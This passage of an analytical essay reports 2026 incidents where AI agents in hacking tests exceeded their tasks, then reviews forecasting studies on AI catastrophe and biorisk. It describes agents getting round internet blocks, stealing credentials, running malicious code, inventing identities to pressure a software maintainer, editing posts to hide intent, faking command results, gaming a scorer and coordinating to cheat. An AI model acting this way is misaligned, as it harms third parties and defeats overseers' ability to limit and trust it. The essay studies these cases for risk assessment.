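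In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people, and one left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used.

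AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects, and it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It also said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

### Were these only failures of oversight?

The three cases differ in ways that matter to the dispute.

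| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got round the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| What agents were told | Use only the specified flaw | Find the flag, in a simulation with no internet | Solve the challenge, with no list of forbidden actions online |
| Did they recognise that they had gone too far? | Often | One model carried on, one explained it away, one stopped | Unclear |
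| Known harm | Stolen credentials, code and private data | Stolen credentials and data, and malicious code run on 15 systems | None found |
| First noticed by | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security staff |

The oversight explanation fits Anthropic's case best. The company told its models that nothing they could reach was real, set no limits on where they could look for the flag, and left them with internet access. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But it thinks Mythos 5 went too far in publishing the package, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

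AISI's mistakes were about permission. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI acknowledged in its technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Willison (2026), a software developer, therefore wrote that AISI itself had "accidentally attacked other companies". In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its task. But agents behaved the same way in other runs, when they had all the instructions they needed.

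The same explanation fits the Hugging Face attack much less well. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only one program, through one flaw, and they discussed this limit at length. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues searched between 10 and 30 records for an agent that had decided the attack was an intended part of its task, and found none. The August investigation contradicts Fortune's (2026) July report that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

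The agents also used some unusual techniques. They found several previously unknown flaws, shared them, and divided up the work of exploiting them. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

Agents also behaved this way outside hacking tests, when nobody had asked them to hack anything. In May an agent whose job was to complete a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break through the server to the internet. Another agent in training had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no such setting, so the agent took full control of the computer and changed the time itself.

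#### Opportunity and behaviour

A failure of oversight explains how agents could reach outside systems, but not why only some attacked them. AISI's runs come closest to a comparison because several models faced the same challenges with the same open internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action in one of its 35 runs, so the other nine cases must come from Mythos 5's 43 runs. The remaining five models took no such action in 44 runs.

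This suggests the model matters as well as the set-up. However, the runs were not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind. The other models may also have stayed within bounds because they were less capable rather than better behaved.

Impossible tasks clearly played a large part in the OpenAI incident. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents.

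OpenAI's own investigation makes the incident look less like an accident. It found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for accessing off-limits parts of a computer. Both behaviours became more common during training that contributed to the main model. This is an engineering failure, but it is also how many safety researchers expected the danger to arise, with a system learning to pursue a reward by means its developers didn't want. Supporters of the two readings largely agree about this evidence but disagree about what to call it.

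### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI and the independent investigators disagree about the agents' motives. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues classified 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and estimated that about 60% were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

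These figures are rough. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. In both accounts, though, the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

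Of the 100 agents, 66 had a general interest in getting credentials or control of shared computers, which is the kind of intermediate aim that instrumental convergence predicts. None of this involved hatred of people, which Russell's version of the danger does not require.

The evidence is mixed on another such aim, staying switched on. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results would help the others. One was asked to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. These agents put the group's search for a way to cheat ahead of finishing their own tasks.

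Deception was common, but agents mostly aimed it at software. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had faked the results of commands, always in small tests. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and only rarely about hiding from people. AISI's case is more worrying in this respect because an agent invented identities to deceive a person.

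Some agents wrote moral objections in their notes but seldom acted on them. One agent refused to join the attack because it was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher from a hacked account. A third wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In about 1,300 records, the investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

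The behaviour was milder than what people fear. Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to copy themselves elsewhere or escape, and AISI's agents did not try to break out of their enclosure. OpenAI's agents did escape, but they never found a general way to cheat the test.

### What a few cases can and cannot prove

A single well-documented case can refute the claim that something can't happen. According to Out-Law, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products. That is hard to believe of the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face found it first and reported it to the police. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server, and both companies had identified some of the same stolen credentials. The suggested motive doesn't fit AISI either, since it has no model to sell. Anthropic's account rested mainly on its own review when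 it was published, and both Anthropic and AISI were then discussing an independent review with METR.

We can't estimate from these cases how often agents do this. Anthropic found it in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found it in ten of 122, or about one in 12. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times higher, although both sets of runs include Mythos 5. The rates differ mostly because a larger share of AISI's runs gave an agent both a reason and an opportunity to attack something real.

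Even within the Hugging Face case, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and 700 joined. That is 3.5% if it launched 20,000, but over 90% of the agents that had already spent four hours on the message board joined. Agents may have joined because others had, so their decisions may not have been independent.

We can't infer a trend from the timing either. The three disclosures came within a few weeks of each other, but Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April and were found only because OpenAI's announcement prompted a search. Other incidents may be uncounted because nobody has searched for them.

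It is equally hard to say how the problem would grow as companies use more agents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. As a hypothetical example, if these protections reduced the rate of attacks from 1% of long, difficult tasks to 0.01%, a million such tasks would still produce 100 attacks. None of the investigators measured the real rates for everyday work. AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

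According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation should determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused their behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI left both questions out of the six-day investigation. OpenAI's own findings about training address part of the second question, but outsiders have not checked them.

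## What results would change each side's mind

People who accept the same account of the Hugging Face attack still disagree about what it means for the future. They might make more progress if each side said in advance which results would change its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with AI catastrophe and biology.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about existential risk from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

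For eight weeks the two groups argued on an online forum and in video calls that each paired one sceptic with one worried participant. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4.

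In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

Participants and organisers also proposed about 250 questions that might narrow the gap, nearly all with answers due by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The organisers could then work out how far apart any two people would be once they knew the answer.

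One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows the estimates of the pair on whom the question had a typical effect.

| | Sceptic's chance of catastrophe | Worried participant's chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
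| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would push these two further apart, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would hardly move. A "no" would bring them closer. Combining their forecasts gives "yes" a 22% chance, so on average the answer should narrow the gap by about one point, or roughly 5%. Other sceptics would react more strongly. The median sceptic would move from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but thought that answer only 1% likely.

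The median member of each group would not change their estimate at all in response to some widely debated developments, such as the American economy growing by 4% a year or the US government making companies test AI systems before release. Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence would not change the median member's estimate either, partly because some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

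Of the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant would lower their own estimate from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, widen the gap between the two sides, because the researchers would probably not halve their estimates, which would make the worried group slightly more worried.

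### What we can answer by the end of 2026

The METR question could resolve "yes" at any time but can resolve "no" only at its deadline. Most of the expected convergence would come from a "no", so the two sides have little reason to think the question will bring their views together before 2031.

The experiments of 2026 don't yet justify a "yes". The question requires real-world conditions or a test that closely imitates them. AI models have copied themselves from one computer to another, but in simplified tests, and nobody measured whether the copies would survive attempts to remove them. The question is also loosely worded. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a reader asked whether avoiding shutdown meant running several copies that restart one another, or something much harder, such as breaking into secure private computing clusters.

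Another question, closer to being answered, is whether a developer will try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after the system seeks power. Qualifying behaviour includes hacking on the system's own initiative, which OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. But a judge would still have to decide whether stopping a test or restricting a model counts as disabling it. Even after a "yes", the two groups would still disagree, because the median worried participant's estimate would rise to 30% and the median sceptic's only to 0.2%.

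A third question is whether AI can be shown to deceive human experts over a sustained period. The agent that invented identities in AISI's test does not show this, because the software maintainer it tried to deceive rejected its code.

### What forecasters said about biology

People may not react to evidence as they predict. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% if AI caused a major disaster and then a larger one within three years. When the group spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the figure was 17%, below their starting estimate. The worried participants also expected new AI policies to change their views little, yet three of them had already changed their estimates because of political attention to AI.

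Two panels on biological risk each estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. They allow a better check because researchers have since obtained some of the results the panels considered.

| | Panel on AI capabilities | Panel on the novice trial |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters behind the figures | 46 experts in biology and biosecurity | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists |
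| Outbreak | Kills more than 100,000 people | Kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage |
| Starting estimate | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| After a result on a written test | 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists | Not asked |
| After a result on practical work | 1.25% if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeed and 5% without; 1.3% if 50% with AI succeed |
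| After the actual trial | Not asked | 0.2% |

A high score on a written test multiplied the first panel's estimate by five, while a trial showing fivefold uplift only slightly more than doubled the second panel's. This does not necessarily mean that a written test carries more weight than a trial, because the size of a shift also depends on how surprising the result would be.

A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result, weighted by each result's probability. Someone at 0.3% who would move to 1.5% after a result can give that result at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. The first panel had to imagine a test in early 2026, and its members could say they would shift a lot because most of them thought AI was still years from matching the virologists.

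*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that o3 had already matched the virologists by the time the second panel made its forecasts. If the first panel's answers were a reliable guide, we might have expected the second panel to start near 1.5%. It started at 0.3%, even though its definition covered more outbreaks. The second panel had different members, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise. The test may also have seemed less important once AI had passed it. Asking the first panel the same question again would help separate these explanations.

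The first panel's answers also give reason for caution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, its experts put the risk at 1.5% if an AI scored highly on a written test, but at only 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, which is much closer to the feared harm. Perhaps the experts assumed that an AI with expert knowledge would help trained people too. The estimates may also have been too rough for the difference to mean anything.

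The second panel's risk estimates are more orderly, rising as more novices succeed. After the real trial found no significant uplift, Parry and colleagues questioned 65 of the 77 forecasters again; 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell slightly, which seems reasonable for such a small trial.

We can't use the two panels to calculate how many benchmark results equal one trial, because the panels differed in their members, the outbreaks they considered and what they already knew. For the claim that AI enables beginners to make a virus, the trial deserves more weight because it measured what beginners did. A written test is cheaper and quicker, so its best use is to show when a new trial is needed.

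Precautions complicate both kinds of forecast. The first panel's experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% when they assumed that AI companies would make their safeguards harder to get round and that the law would require firms selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. An alarming result might therefore lower the risk if it led governments to act. Some worried participants in the 2023 project gave a similar reason why they would feel safer if METR found dangerous abilities. Forecasters should give separate estimates with and without a government response, so that readers can tell whether a low estimate reflects confidence in governments or doubt about the danger.

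### A procedure for judging one risk

These projects suggest a way to judge a single claim about a risk:

1. State the claim with a date and a threshold.
2. Place the capability on the readiness scale.
3. Measure the risk's attention share.
4. Name the result that would count against the claim.
5. Fix the test before anyone knows the result.

Researchers could repeat the novice biology trial with the models available at the end of 2026. One testable prediction is that, in a trial finished by the end of 2027, at least 25% of beginners with AI will complete all three core tasks, compared with about 5% of those with only the internet. This is specific enough to check, whereas "AI could help terrorists make a virus" is too vague. The second panel has already estimated what such a result would mean for the risk of an outbreak.

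*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about a popular podcast's debates over AI, divides the arguments into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The trial would test a factual premise, that beginners with AI can do the work, and a causal one, that AI is the reason they can. It couldn't settle moral questions such as how much freedom researchers should give up to reduce the risk.

On the readiness scale, the ability is still at the theoretical step. A positive trial would move it only to the laboratory step, because the organisers supply the equipment and materials. The trial also uses a harmless virus, though most members of the second panel thought success with it would correlate closely with the ability to make influenza. Anyone who doubts this link should say so before the trial starts.

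Existing news counts are too coarse to measure the attention share, because they group biological weapons with fraud and disinformation under malicious use. A researcher could sample articles that report harm from AI and count how many warn that it could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. The count should come before the trial's results, because those results will prompt new articles.

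To decide whether the risk is overrated, the researcher also needs to estimate its expected harm. If the trial supported the claim, the second panel's estimate would rise by 0.4 percentage points. If every outbreak killed 100,000 people, this increase would mean 400 more expected deaths in the year. The researcher could then compare that number with estimates for other AI risks over the same period.

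Suppose the trial has 80 people in each group. If the claim is true, at least 20 people in the AI group should succeed. With a true success rate of 25%, 12 or fewer would succeed only about 2% of the time, so the organisers could agree that such a result counts against the claim. If about four people in the internet group succeeded, 20 or more successes in the AI group would support the claim, while 13 to 19 would suggest that AI helps but leave the 25% threshold undecided. The claim would also fail if both groups did equally well.

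The second panel expects the claim to fail. Its revised forecast for a 2026 repeat was 7% success with AI, or about 6 people out of 80. For a 2030 repeat, the median forecast was 11%, or about 9 people. Twelve or fewer successes would not rule out a smaller benefit.

Before the trial begins, the organisers should publish the tasks, the models, the safety settings and these cut-offs. People on both sides should also write down how high they would estimate the risk to be after each outcome. Otherwise, a worried person could dismiss a failure by saying that the beginners needed more time, and a sceptic could dismiss a success because the virus was harmless. Either objection might be fair, but others will have little reason to trust it if someone raises it only after the result has gone against them.

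### Why extinction claims resist this

A claim about extinction can have a clear date and threshold, as it did in the 2023 project, but nobody can be sure it is false until 2100 has passed. If it is true, there will be no survivors to score it.

A year without a catastrophe should do little to change a worried person's mind. If they spread a 20% risk evenly over the rest of the century, it should lower their estimate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Sceptics, for their part, must regard any result that would alarm them as unlikely. To be consistent, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to finding evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

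Much of the dispute is also about timing. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of mental work. The median sceptic put the chance of a severe outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, not far from the worried group's 40%. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Rapid AI progress until 2030 would therefore be consistent with the median sceptic's forecast.

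The two groups also disagree about what counts as evidence. Sceptics distrust long theoretical arguments and want to see dangerous behaviour in practice. Many worried participants think people need to understand how to control AI before such behaviour appears. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, as a result, the early signs that would most affect one group would often have little effect on the other. For each sign, the table shows median estimates from the group it would affect.

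| Sign by 2030 | Group it would move | Chance of catastrophe before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a major disaster, then a larger one | Sceptics | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Testers find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 0.1% | 1% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Worried group | 25% | 2% |
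| A capable language model never describes violence, and theory explains why | Worried group | 25% | 8% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Worried group | 25% | 40% |

Some of these signs are poor tests. A disaster that kills thousands of people would come too late to be a useful warning, and a solution judged only by experts the worried group chose would not change the sceptics' median estimate.

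The question about replication is the most promising, because a success could give sceptics the practical demonstration they want, and repeated failures could give worried people a reason to relax. It needs a more precise threshold, such as an AI system spreading to ten computers in a realistic, sealed network and keeping at least one copy running for 30 days while a security team tries to remove it.
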